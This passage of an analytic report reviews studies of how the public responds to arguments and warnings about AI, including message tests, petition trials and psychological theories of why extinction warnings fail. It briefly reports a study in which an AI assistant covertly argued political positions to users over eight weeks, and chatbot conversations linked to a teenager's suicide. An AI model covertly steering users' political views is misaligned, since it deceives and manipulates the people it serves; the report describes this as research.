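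Both polls measured preferences, so neither shows how persuasive the China argument is. A voter who picks regulation in a survey might change sides after a month of advertisements about Chinese weapons. Finding out would take a survey experiment. An early one tested messages about an arms race with China, and GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* concluded from it that anyone warning the public about such a race needs to explain the policy trade-offs. The argument probably has an audience, since some conservatives in the focus groups that Engagious ran in the summer of 2026 worried about falling behind China.

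### Growth, medicine and public services

The most useful test of arguments in favour of AI is *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) by Teneo, a consultancy that advises companies on how to persuade the public and politicians. It describes a survey of 2,004 British adults in February 2026. One group, chosen at random, read nothing, and each of the other five read one argument for AI of 126 to 144 words. Everyone then said whether they supported or opposed the increasing use of AI in the United Kingdom.

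The intervals below are approximate. They are calculated from the size of each group (326 to 343 people) and don't account for any weighting of the data.

| Argument | Support | Difference from control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 45% | | |
| AI will revolutionise public services | 56% | +11 | 3 to 19 |
| AI will transform everyday life | 52% | +7 | −1 to 15 |
| AI will make Britain a global success story | 48% | +3 | −5 to 11 |
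| AI can make us all better off | 46% | +1 | −7 to 9 |
| AI can be safe and responsible | 45% | 0 | −8 to 8 |

The argument about public services is the only one with a clear effect, which would still be significant at the 5% level after adjusting for the testing of five arguments. It also did 10 points better than the promise of personal prosperity (95% interval 2 to 18). Its 4-point lead over the argument about everyday life could easily be due to chance (95% interval −4 to 12), so Teneo's statement that only one argument "really changed minds" is too strong. The true effect of the public services argument may also be smaller than the estimated 11 points, because the highest of five noisy estimates is usually too high.

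Teneo concludes that modest promises work better than dramatic ones. The two arguments about practical help came first and second, ahead of both economic arguments. But the top-ranked text also made ambitious promises, offering new treatments for cancer and dementia and better detection of terrorists alongside faster diagnosis and shorter waits in the National Health Service (NHS). Teneo bases its conclusion on what people said afterwards. Of the 186 people who read the text and liked it, 27% mentioned shorter NHS waiting times, 24% mentioned less paperwork for frontline staff, and 13% mentioned medical research. People can be wrong about what persuaded them, so a real test would compare a text about waiting lists with one about curing cancer.

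Engagious found some similar evidence. Its focus groups also heard a script by a technology optimist, and they did not believe its grand claims about health. Medical research was the one area in Annenberg's survey where more people expected AI to do good than harm, so Americans are not hostile to the subject. They may just find it easier to believe in a shorter wait than in an end to disease.

In Teneo's test, the fifth text tried to reassure readers but surprisingly left support for AI the same as in the control group. It promised testing, regulation and human accountability, which addressed a common worry. When asked for AI's most important drawback, 47% of the public chose fraud and abuse or unpredictable harms. Of those who read the text, 63% found it believable and 60% found it relevant, about as many as for the winning argument. Asking people which message they liked would therefore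 not have revealed that this one was ineffective. It may have failed because it opened by reminding people of the risks, which cancelled out the comfort that followed. Some readers may also have agreed that rules could make AI safe without believing that the government would pass them.

Teneo has an interest in showing that wording changes opinion and that technology companies need help choosing it. Only about one in five of the 502 technology workers it surveyed guessed that the public services argument would do best. Teneo did publish its full texts and group sizes, which is more than many commercial pollsters do. The larger problem is that no participant read an argument for AI alongside a warning about it, so the experiment cannot show whether the promise of better hospitals would outweigh, say, the fear of losing control of AI. A promise about the NHS may also be less persuasive in countries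 without a similar health service.

### How long the change lasts

None of these experiments on AI messages reports a follow-up with participants days or weeks later, so all the effects above are on people who had just finished reading. The closest evidence on durability comes from studies of persuasion on other political questions, and several of those studies used chatbots to persuade people.

| Study | Persuasion | Time until follow-up | What remained |
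|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Contact* | Five-minute chat about the other party | One week | A small part of the effect |
| *Levers of Political Persuasion* | Conversation about British politics | One month | 36–42% of the effect |
| *AI out-persuades* | Conversation with a chatbot or a skilled human | 5–10 months | A much smaller effect for AI, none detectable for humans |

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) shows how quickly an effect can fade. In its main follow-up study, 1,104 Democrats spent five minutes chatting with a bot about either cats and dogs or how Republicans think about the environment. The political chat made those who had it warmer towards Republicans. When 924 of the participants answered again a week later, most of the difference had gone. The remaining difference was about 0.15 standard deviations and was largest among the most extreme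 partisans.

Changes in policy views may last somewhat longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with language models for nine minutes on average. One month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained. The study also tested a 200-word written message, which is much closer to the texts about AI. The conversation was 41% more persuasive, a gap of 2.9 points, so the written message must have moved people by about 7 points. The one-month figures apply only to the conversations, and the effect of a short text may well fade faster than that of an exchange in which people had to reply.

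Most of the change in opinion fades within a year. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a follow-up with 2,782 people 5 to 10 months after persuasive conversations. The chatbot's effect on attitudes had shrunk greatly but was still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect no longer was. In a separate study of charitable giving, neither the chatbot nor professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

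If the effect of Teneo's public services argument faded at the same rate as the effect of the conversations about British politics, between 4 and 5 of the original 11 points would be left after a month. Researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.5 points, and Teneo had about 330. They would also need to recruit extra people at the start, because some would not return for the follow-up. This may be one reason follow-ups are rare, since a sponsor can get a larger and more impressive number by asking straight away.

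Repeating a message may not change opinion much. In the best recent test, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an AI assistant covertly argued for or against a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, during ordinary use between August and September. After eight weeks, it had hardly changed people's views. Some participants may have met the arguments only rarely, because the assistant had to wait for a suitable moment to raise the subject. Campaigners could still argue that people hear about AI every week and that each story might add to the effect of the last. News also differs from an assistant repeating its case, because it brings new events as well as old arguments. Nobody has yet run an eight-week experiment on warnings about AI.

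## Which harms move people to act?

Two studies have compared AI harms by how well they move people to act. Human extinction came last in both, but their results differ on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues found in October 2025 that Americans judged messages about jobs to be the strongest. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, found in 2026 that job losses did much worse than environmental harm. The Americans compared messages with one another, whereas the British participants read about AI's harms and could then sign a real petition.

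### Ranking eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three messages of similar length on each of six themes and asked participants which ones would most motivate them to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician.

They used best-worst ranking, which market researchers call maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each participant answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the participant picked the most compelling and the least compelling. This is easier than putting 18 messages in order, and people can't give them all top marks. The simplest way to score a message is:

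score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

The participants answered 15,945 questions in total, so each message appeared about 3,543 times. A message that people picked as best 1,100 times and as worst 700 times would score (1,100 − 700) / 3,543, or about 0.11. The highest possible score is 1, and a message scores 0 if people pick it as best and worst equally often.

| Theme | Overall result | Groups that stood out |
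|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | Over-65s with adult children responded most strongly |
| Children | Second | Women and over-65s with adult children were especially receptive |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Did best with Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | More often worst than best | Did best with people aged 25–34 |
| Mental health | More often worst than best | Did best with people aged 35–44 |
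| Existential risk | Lowest | Fourth of six among people aged 18–24 |

The scores are relative, so a low score doesn't mean that a message put people off. Because every question produces one best and one worst message, the scores of all 18 must average about zero. Some would be positive and some negative whether all of the messages made people eager to sign a petition or none did. The ranking shows that most people found the extinction messages weaker than the others, but not how many people any message would have moved.

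Existential risk came fourth among the youngest adults and second from last in some other groups, so the paper's abstract goes too far in describing it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". The result for the youngest adults may be due to chance, because a sample of this size probably includes little more than a hundred of them.

Three sentences are also a small sample of a whole theme. One mental health message described somebody for whom AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. It did so badly that it lowered the theme's average, which would otherwise have been zero, higher than the average for inequality. The extinction messages might also have been poorly worded. The success of the nerve agent story, discussed in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, suggests that a well-written message can be strong even when the danger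 is remote. The result for children is more reliable, because the three messages about them varied the least.

People may also be poor judges of what would get them to act. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a study in which people said that gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them. When the researchers tested the messages on 350,000 people, urgent ones that told people what to do worked better.

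Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups also give reason to doubt that concern about jobs leads to political action. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone with this view could pick the jobs message as the strongest of four and still respond by retraining instead of writing to a politician.

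### The people judged likeliest to act

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked for the people campaigners could most easily mobilise. They used Seismic's survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents answered fifteen questions about AI and the world in general by placing themselves on a scale between two opposing statements. The researchers then sorted them into groups.

1. They combined answers that tended to go together, using principal component analysis. For example, several questions about AI and the economy might become a single score for economic optimism. The first three of these scores captured 49% of the variation in the answers.
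2. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the population as a set of overlapping clusters and estimates the probability that each person belongs to each cluster. Each respondent went into the most probable one.
3. They settled on twenty clusters using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for complexity. That left an average of about 500 people per cluster.
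4. They picked out five clusters whose members combined a greater tendency to take civic action with more concern about some aspect of AI or a greater sense that it threatened their jobs. The paper concentrates on two of these.

The "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, are well educated and protest much more often than others in their countries. They use AI a lot and are more willing than most to let it manage their money, but they are twice as likely as the average respondent to think that AI could soon do almost all their work. The "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million, are somewhat older, more affluent and socially progressive. They vote and sign petitions, and they worry more about future generations than about their own jobs. Sixty percent of them think there is too little regulation of AI. Poorer people in the survey were more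 concerned about AI's negative effects, but neither of these groups is poor.

Members of these groups are sensible people to approach first, since somebody who already goes to protests is more likely to go to another. But the researchers chose the groups partly because their members take civic action, so the analysis can't show that a message about AI would mobilise them. Some may be too busy with their existing causes.

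The analysis also doesn't show which message to send them, because the clusters came from the five-country survey in June and the message scores from a separate American survey in October. This gap matters most for the World Guardians, who think about AI's existential risks alongside other global threats such as war and climate change. A warning that does badly with the average American might do well with them.

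### A trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab's trial came closer to measuring action. The lab tested 11 arguments about AI on 3,467 British adults. The arguments covered harms such as environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction. The lab measured participants' willingness to act and offered them a real petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter signed.

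In its summary for Waging Nonviolence, a magazine about protest movements, the lab reports that environmental harm was the strongest predictor of willingness to act and extinction the weakest. On the lab's 0-to-100 index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

A score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people acted. Since the top argument scored exactly 100, the lab probably rescaled its results, and the meaning of 14 then depends on what 0 stands for. The summary gives neither the formula nor the share of each group that signed. Two invented examples show how much this matters, supposing for simplicity that the index measured only signatures:

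- **If 0 means that nobody signed**, the scores are proportions of the top result. Environmental harm might have persuaded 42% to sign and extinction 6%, because 6 is about 14% of 42.
- **If 0 means the share who would have signed anyway**, the scores measure only the increase. Suppose that share was 21%. Environmental harm might have raised it to 28% and extinction to 22%, because an increase of 1 point is about 14% of an increase of 7.

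Both examples are consistent with an overall signing rate of about a quarter. In one, the extinction argument would be disastrous for a campaign, while in the other, the best argument gets only six more signatures per hundred people than the worst. If the lab also included stated intentions in the index, as its focus on "willingness to act" suggests, the scores would be even harder to translate into signatures.

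If the lab split participants equally between the 11 arguments, about 315 people read each one. With a signing rate of around 25%, the 95% interval for the difference between any two groups would extend about 7 percentage points either way. Chance could easily produce a gap of 6 points but would be very unlikely to produce one of 36, so the order of the arguments in the middle of the ranking is less certain than the order of those at the ends.

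The signatures also don't show that reading the arguments caused a quarter of participants to act, since some would have signed without reading anything. Only about 3% signed in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, where people had to follow a link to another website at the end of the survey. A difference this large probably comes more from the petitions and how easy they were to sign than from what people had read about AI.

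#### Is anger the key?

The lab found that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. It had expected anger to matter. Its earlier article for Waging Nonviolence (2025) listed five factors that decide whether a movement spreads, starting with a sense of shared injustice.

The evidence for anger is weaker than the evidence for the ranking, because the lab could randomise what people read but not how they felt. Somebody who already resented technology companies might have become angry and signed after reading any of the 11 arguments. In that case, making other people angry would not necessarily make them sign. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes a study of 24,785 Change.org petitions and the social media posts that shared them, which found that outrage helped petitions spread but didn't always lead people to sign.

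The lab also linked action to concern for other people and to harms that seemed close in time. Trippenbach and colleagues agree that closeness in time matters but put more weight on whether people feel that a danger affects them personally. Battiston and colleagues' results support the role of concern for others, at least for jobs. Their pessimistic statement made people more likely to want government intervention without making them think their own jobs were at greater risk.

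### Why the two studies disagree about jobs

| | Trippenbach and colleagues | Social Change Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,063 Americans | 3,467 British adults |
| Task | Pick the best and worst of four messages, 15 times | Read about a harm, then decide whether to act |
| Environmental harm | Not tested | First (100) |
| Jobs | First | Much lower (58) |
| Children or relationships | Second (children) | Lower still (relationships, 38) |
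| Extinction | Last | Last (14) |

The disagreement comes partly from the choice of harms. None of the 18 messages in the American test was about the environment, so the test couldn't show whether the environment would rank above jobs. The harms that appear on both lists are in the same order, with jobs ahead of relationships or children, and extinction last. The match is loose, because the lab's argument about relationships wasn't specifically about children, and a parent might care much more about a child's attachment to a chatbot than about an adult's.

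A difference between Britain and the United States is possible but has less support. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten British people are worried about AI's economic impact and six in ten think it will eliminate more jobs than it creates. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations, Social Change Lab had planned message experiments in both countries, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

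The difference in method probably explains more. Someone who sees a message about jobs beside one about human extinction may pick the jobs message because it sounds more believable. Someone who reads only the jobs message has nothing to compare it with and must decide whether the issue is worth acting on. The same person can therefore respond differently to the two tasks.

In an experiment, Battiston and colleagues tested a warning about jobs on Americans and Europeans and measured their willingness to sign petitions. In the pessimistic statement, written as a speech, a politician warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the share who mentioned job losses when explaining their views by 12.1 points. Yet it had no clear effect on willingness to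 sign any of the petitions, and the researchers found no significant differences between the countries. If Americans were unusually ready to act over jobs, the experiment should have shown some sign of it. The promise to protect workers may have weakened the statement as a call to action, since people who expect a politician to solve a problem have less reason to sign a petition about it.

These findings are consistent with a gap between the harms people name and those they act on. Social Change Lab describes job loss as the harm people mention most without prompting, but it ranked well below environmental harm in the trial. In Annenberg's American survey, the environment ranked only fifth among the areas where people expected AI to do harm. People can name a harm with little thought and no commitment, but to act they also need to believe that somebody is responsible and that their own effort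 might make a difference.

The lab suggests that environmental harm moves people to act because a data centre needs planning permission and a water permit, which local people can oppose. That is a good explanation for the protests against data centres, but it applies less obviously to the trial, where the petition was about AI regulation in general. Participants' existing feelings about data centres may have influenced their responses. They may also have found measurable water and electricity use easier to believe in than a forecast about jobs.

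To find out how much each difference matters, researchers could test the same set of messages, including some on the environment, in both countries. Half of the participants would do the ranking exercise, and each of the others would read one message and decide whether to sign. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between signing rates of 25% and 30%, researchers would need about 1,250 readers per message in each country, or 27,500 for 11 messages in both countries. They should also write several versions of each message, because with only one they would again be unable to tell whether the theme was weak or the message was badly written.

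### Changing minds and collecting signatures

The best evidence that persuasion and mobilisation work differently comes from a study of other political causes. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Some of the researchers work at the British government's AI Security Institute. Participants talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes. For most of them, the chatbot argued for one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare, while the control group talked to it about something neutral.

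Everyone then had the chance to sign. The researchers counted people as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, accepted future emails from the organisation and clicked a button. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Informing people about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for the petition but the worst way to get them to sign it, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act added 21.2 points, and building from small commitments to larger ones added 20.6. A chatbot that could combine all the strategies did best, adding 23.7 points.

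The researchers found no significant correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing, either across the eight strategies (r = 0.18) or across the 15 combinations of chatbot and instructions in the first experiment (r = 0.05). Neither result is conclusive. With only 15 combinations, a true correlation of 0.5 could easily have produced a result this close to zero. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes a correlation hard to detect. The poor result for information is stronger evidence, because it compares one approach on both outcomes.

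Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. Most people already favour stricter regulation of AI, so a campaign for it may gain more by asking supporters to do something specific than by looking for an argument to persuade opponents.

The choice of harm might still matter to those supporters. The experiments tested eight ways of arguing for the same petitions, so they did not compare warnings about different harms. The effects on signing were fairly consistent across the petitions, and a subject as remote and frightening as nuclear weapons did not stop people from signing. That is somewhat encouraging for people who campaign on catastrophic risks, but the participants were paid to talk to the chatbot, and many people would not give a campaigner seven minutes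 in ordinary life.

### Should campaigners lead with extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with harms people can easily relate to, and argue that this could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A public outcry over chatbots and suicide, for example, might lead to compulsory safety tests before companies release a model, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. These measures could also help with more dangerous systems. The researchers compare this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy security grew into one lasting political agenda.

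Public concern about everyday harms may not lead to broader AI safety measures. A government could respond to an outcry by setting an age limit for chatbots and changing nothing else. Stopping a data centre would protect a town's water supply without making any AI system safer, though enough moratoriums could slow the industry down. To make AI safer, a campaign that leads with everyday harms therefore needs to win more than the obvious remedies for those harms.

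Both studies also come from organisations with a stake in the answer. Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They argue on psychological grounds that warnings of extinction fail, then present the message test as validation. Their advice would have been harder to give if the extinction message had come first in that test.

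Social Change Lab advises campaigners and their funders. Its proposal on Manifund listed the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors, which has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI. Such a donor would welcome a trial in which environmental harm ranks first. But the proposal also promised findings that AI safety campaigners could use, and many of them would surely have liked extinction to rank higher. The lab could settle much of the doubt by publishing the signatures for each group in the trial.

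One reply from people who defend the extinction frame is that a movement doesn't depend on the average person. Trippenbach and colleagues concede in a footnote that early warnings of mortal danger moved the AI safety community to act. They consider that community unusual, but a campaign may need only a few unusual people if they give it years of work. Counting petition signatures doesn't distinguish future organisers from people who soon forget the issue.

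Suppose one reader in 500 becomes a committed volunteer after reading a warning of extinction, compared with one in 1,000 after reading about the environment. The extinction message would then recruit twice as many volunteers from the same number of readers. But a group of 315 people who read it would probably contain no such volunteer, and researchers would need about 23,000 people per group to detect the difference reliably. Neither study could have found an effect like this, and both would still have ranked extinction last if it did worse with other readers.

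The argument shows only that the extinction frame could be better than it looks. Early members of the AI safety community mostly heard about extinction, so we can't tell from their history how many people would have joined after hearing a different message. Warnings about jobs or the environment may also produce a few unusually committed people, but no published experiment seems to have followed participants long enough to count them.

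Defenders of extinction warnings can also point out that campaigners don't always need mass public support. The campaign group ControlAI, which warns of extinction, has persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures. A politician who hears the case in a private meeting has more time to consider it than somebody who reads a few sentences in a survey. This success doesn't contradict the message tests, which were about the general public.

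A campaigner who thinks AI may kill everyone, but talks only about water bills because that message tests well, is hiding their main reason for campaigning. Supporters who find out might feel used, and opponents would certainly criticise it. Trippenbach and colleagues' plan avoids this dishonesty only if campaigners openly explain how the everyday harms connect to the larger danger.

The two studies give campaigners a reason to lead with something more concrete than extinction when petitioning the general public, though it is not yet known how many signatures this would gain. There is hardly any evidence on whether it would also help recruit committed supporters. Campaign groups are well placed to collect that evidence because they already send appeals to thousands of people. They could randomly assign people to different appeals and see who is still volunteering a year later.

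## Why might warnings of extinction fail to move people, and do real incidents change that?

Extinction came last in both of the tests that compared AI harms, but the low scores don't explain why. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction warnings fail because people avoid thinking about death, have a poor feel for exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers that have no link to their own lives. Any of these would produce the same low score, so a message test can't distinguish between them. It also can't rule out the simpler explanation that most people understand the warning but don't believe it.

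### Avoiding thoughts of death

Terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s, holds that people know they will die and would be constantly anxious if they had no defences against this knowledge. One defence is to hold more tightly to things that will outlast them, such as a nation or a religion. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention and then set off these defences, so that most people dismiss it.

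In a typical experiment from 1994, American students wrote about either their own death or watching television, then read two essays, one praising the United States and one criticising it. Those who had written about death showed a stronger preference for the patriotic essay's author. Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Many Labs 4*, repeated this experiment in 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants. They wanted to know whether replications work better when the original researchers help design them, but couldn't find out because the effect didn't appear with or without that help.

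Defenders of the theory objected to which laboratories and participants the analysis included. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, describes how Haaf and colleagues reanalysed the data under many different inclusion rules and starting assumptions. Most of their analyses gave evidence against the effect, which is a stronger result than failing to find it.

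Other replications have also failed. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all*, pooled several failed replications of their own and found no effect that differed significantly from zero, though they caution that recruiting people online may have contributed. Sætrevik and Sjåstad, in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, tested whether reminders of death made Norwegians more patriotic and found no such effect. More than 800 published studies have tested whether these reminders change people's values, but journals prefer positive results, so the number of studies is a poor guide to whether they do. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) suggests that a recent review of all these studies may have discredited the theory.

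In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife and colleagues (2025) confirmed one part of the theory, that researchers can prompt people to think about death. The study had 3,447 participants at 22 laboratories in 11 countries. The effect was strongest when the researchers measured it immediately, whereas the classic theory held that people first push such thoughts away, so that they surface only after a delay.

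Warnings of extinction may therefore make people think about death, but there is little reason to think this makes them cling to their existing views. Even if it did, not every audience would reject the warning, since someone who already deeply distrusts Silicon Valley might become more hostile to AI. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite research on cancer care, in which people were reluctant to discuss death even with relatives they trusted. That reluctance might well make people change the subject when a friend brings up extinction, whether or not terror management theory is right.

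### Underestimating growth

Evidence that people underestimate exponential growth is much stronger. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue a series of rapidly rising numbers, and most guessed far too low. For example, suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every month. After four months it is 16, and the last step added 8. Someone who expects it to keep adding 8 a month will predict 80 after twelve months, but the answer is 4,096.

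Many warnings about AI assume growth of this kind, in which AI systems help build better systems, which then improve the next ones even faster. A person who imagines steady progress will think the dangerous systems are decades away. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research by Schonger and Sele showing that highly educated people make the same mistake, even when they know about the bias.

In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected and only 8% said slower, which suggests that the public has underestimated AI's growth. But people who are surprised by a technology can start to fear it, and by October most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Underestimating AI's growth evidently doesn't stop people from worrying about it. People can also accept an expert's estimate that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone without extrapolating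 anything themselves.

If the bias weakens warnings, campaigners may be able to reduce it. In experiments on infectious disease, Schonger and Sele found that people made smaller errors when they learned how long cases took to double than when they saw a percentage growth rate. Campaigners could likewise give the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can complete.

### Dangers that feel remote

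The third explanation relies on the self-reference effect. Rogers, Kuiper and Kirker (1977), in *Self-Reference and the Encoding of Personal Information*, asked people questions about a list of adjectives, such as whether a word was long, what it meant or whether it described them. People remembered the words best when they had considered whether the words described them. Many later experiments have confirmed this, but they tested memory, so they are weak evidence about what makes people care about extinction.

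Trippenbach and colleagues argue that stories about job disruption, bias and extinction may seem abstract and far removed from daily life. Their results don't fit this explanation very well, because jobs came first in their message test. People can also be concerned without feeling personally threatened, since more than twice as many Americans expect AI to reduce job opportunities as fear for their own jobs.

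Trippenbach and colleagues also use a better-supported idea, the availability heuristic, to explain why reports about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot had such an effect on the public. Tversky and Kahneman described this heuristic in 1973. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Until recently, the only examples people could recall of an AI escaping human control came from films. If availability explains the difference, the extinction frame's disadvantage would shrink as soon as something similar happened, even on a small scale and to strangers.

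### Dread, fear and anger

One well-known theory of risk implies that extinction should frighten people more than almost anything else. Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) summarised studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how fatal, voluntary and familiar they were. Two broad qualities explained most of the pattern: "dread", which combined a potential for catastrophe with a lack of control, and "unknown" risk, which covered hazards that were new, invisible or poorly understood. The more dread people felt about a hazard, the more they wanted it strictly regulated. American students and members of the League of Women Voters rated nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth.

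A superhuman machine that nobody can switch off sounds both dreadful and unknown in Slovic's sense. This fits with polls in which most Americans say they are concerned about human survival and want AI companies to meet safety standards. But Slovic was explaining how risky people think something is, which may not explain whether they act on their concern.

In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), Kim Witte tried to explain when frightened people act. In Witte's model, a person who receives a warning makes two judgements.

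1. The person considers whether the threat is serious and whether it is likely to affect them. If not, they ignore the message.
2. If the threat seems real, they ask whether there is a remedy that works and whether they are capable of carrying it out. Psychologists call this belief efficacy.

People who perceive a serious threat try to reduce the danger if they believe they can do something effective about it. Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear by denying the problem or refusing to think about it. For example, a smoker who doesn't believe they can quit may turn the cigarette packet over to hide the picture of a diseased lung.

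Later evidence suggests that efficacy makes fear more persuasive, but not that fear backfires without it. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled studies covering more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages generally worked, and worked better when they told people what to do. The researchers found no conditions in which the messages made matters worse. Most of these studies dealt with health, where people can often act alone, for example by using a condom or seeing a doctor. There is no equivalent for AI, where voting or writing to a politician helps only if many others do it too.

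Warnings of extinction often leave out the remedy. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he hadn't answered the most essential question, what people were supposed to do about it. If Witte is right, that omission would hurt a campaign more than people's reluctance to think about death. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are consistent with this, since helping people plan how they would act produced more signatures than informing them about the issue.

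Anger is the other emotion that researchers connect with action. According to *The effects of communicating climate change threat* (Spaiser, Dunn and colleagues, 2024), people tend to become anxious and withdraw when they can't tell where a threat comes from or what would stop it, whereas people become angry when they can identify a culprit and see something to be done.

In one experiment, 570 British residents watched a video of about six minutes, either one about the threat of climate change or a control. The climate video made people angrier, and angrier people were more willing to act. But participants who valued conformity and tradition over individual freedom became less angry and less willing to act, and their authoritarian attitudes strengthened. The researchers think these people redirected their anger from those in power to people who don't conform.

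The sample was young and mostly female, and the study measured only what participants said they were willing to do. The researchers randomly assigned the videos but not how angry participants felt, so some of the link between anger and willingness may reflect what kind of person gets angry about the climate. Still, the result for authoritarians is a reason for AI campaigns not to assume that anger will be directed at AI companies.

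Anger alone rarely leads people to act collectively. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combined 182 results from research on protest and similar behaviour. A sense of injustice, a belief that the group could succeed and identification with the group each predicted collective action, with medium-sized effects. Injustice was a better predictor when people felt it as an emotion, such as anger, than when they only judged something unfair. Identity predicted action best when it was political, as when someone thinks of themselves as a trade unionist and not just as a worker. Identifying with a group also seemed to strengthen anger and confidence in the group's success, since people who do so take its wrongs personally and expect others to turn up.

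The most serious problem for the extinction frame may be that the group under threat is all of humanity, which is not organised and has no members who feel more wronged than the rest. Illustrators, parents and the residents of a town with a planned data centre are much easier to organise. People who use the extinction frame can still name a culprit, however. Coxon accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and Quinnipiac University found that month that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% had not much.

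No study of AI risk seems to have tested any of these explanations directly, by randomly varying the proposed cause and then measuring what people do. The table lists the closest evidence.

| Account | Expected response to a warning of extinction | Closest evidence on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance of death | People notice it, then dismiss it | Low rankings, but no measure of thoughts about death |
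| Exponential growth bias | People think the danger is far off | Half of Americans say AI is moving faster than they expected |
| Self-reference | People find it hard to relate to | Nearer harms rank higher; stories about one victim worry people slightly more |
| Dread | Strong concern and demand for rules | Polls show both |
| Fear with efficacy | People act if they see a remedy that works | No published comparison of warnings with and without a remedy |
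| Anger and identity | People act if they blame somebody and belong to a wronged group | Anger went with action in Social Change Lab's trial, but the lab didn't randomise it |

### The hard case of nuclear war

The movement against nuclear weapons is evidence against the idea that people shut out messages about mass death. In June 1982, about a million people gathered in New York to demand an end to the arms race. In November 1983, around 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves say the film mobilised the public.

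They answer the objection in a footnote, arguing that nuclear destruction wasn't abstract, since it had already happened to two cities and every schoolchild had seen pictures of Hiroshima. Many millions in 1983 also remembered the firebombing of other cities in the Second World War. People with such memories had built the movement of the 1950s and 1960s that led to the first treaties. Nuclear war therefore had a personal meaning that an AI takeover lacks.

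This supports the explanation about personal reference, but it makes it harder to believe that reminders of death lead people to reject a message. Photographs of Hiroshima were among the most powerful material in the campaign against nuclear weapons, and they should have weakened the campaign if that explanation were right.

People seem to need a real example of a danger, but they don't need to have lived through it themselves. Most of the Americans who marched against nuclear weapons in 1982 had never lived in a bombed city and knew about bombing from pictures, lessons and other people's accounts. Nuclear war still topped the list of likely causes of extinction in YouGov's 2025 poll, when few people with adult memories of the Second World War were left.

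Efficacy, anger and identity also fit the nuclear case. The American campaign of the early 1980s made the simple demand that both superpowers freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. The governments responsible were easy to name, and churches, doctors and town meetings gave people a group to join. The case shows that a mass movement can form around a threat as frightening as human extinction, but not which of the three factors was essential, since all were present at once.

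It is harder to convince people that AI is dangerous than it was with nuclear weapons, because many people use AI in everyday life. By March 2026, half of Americans had used AI to look something up, and most of them had come to no serious harm.

### The July incident and the focus groups

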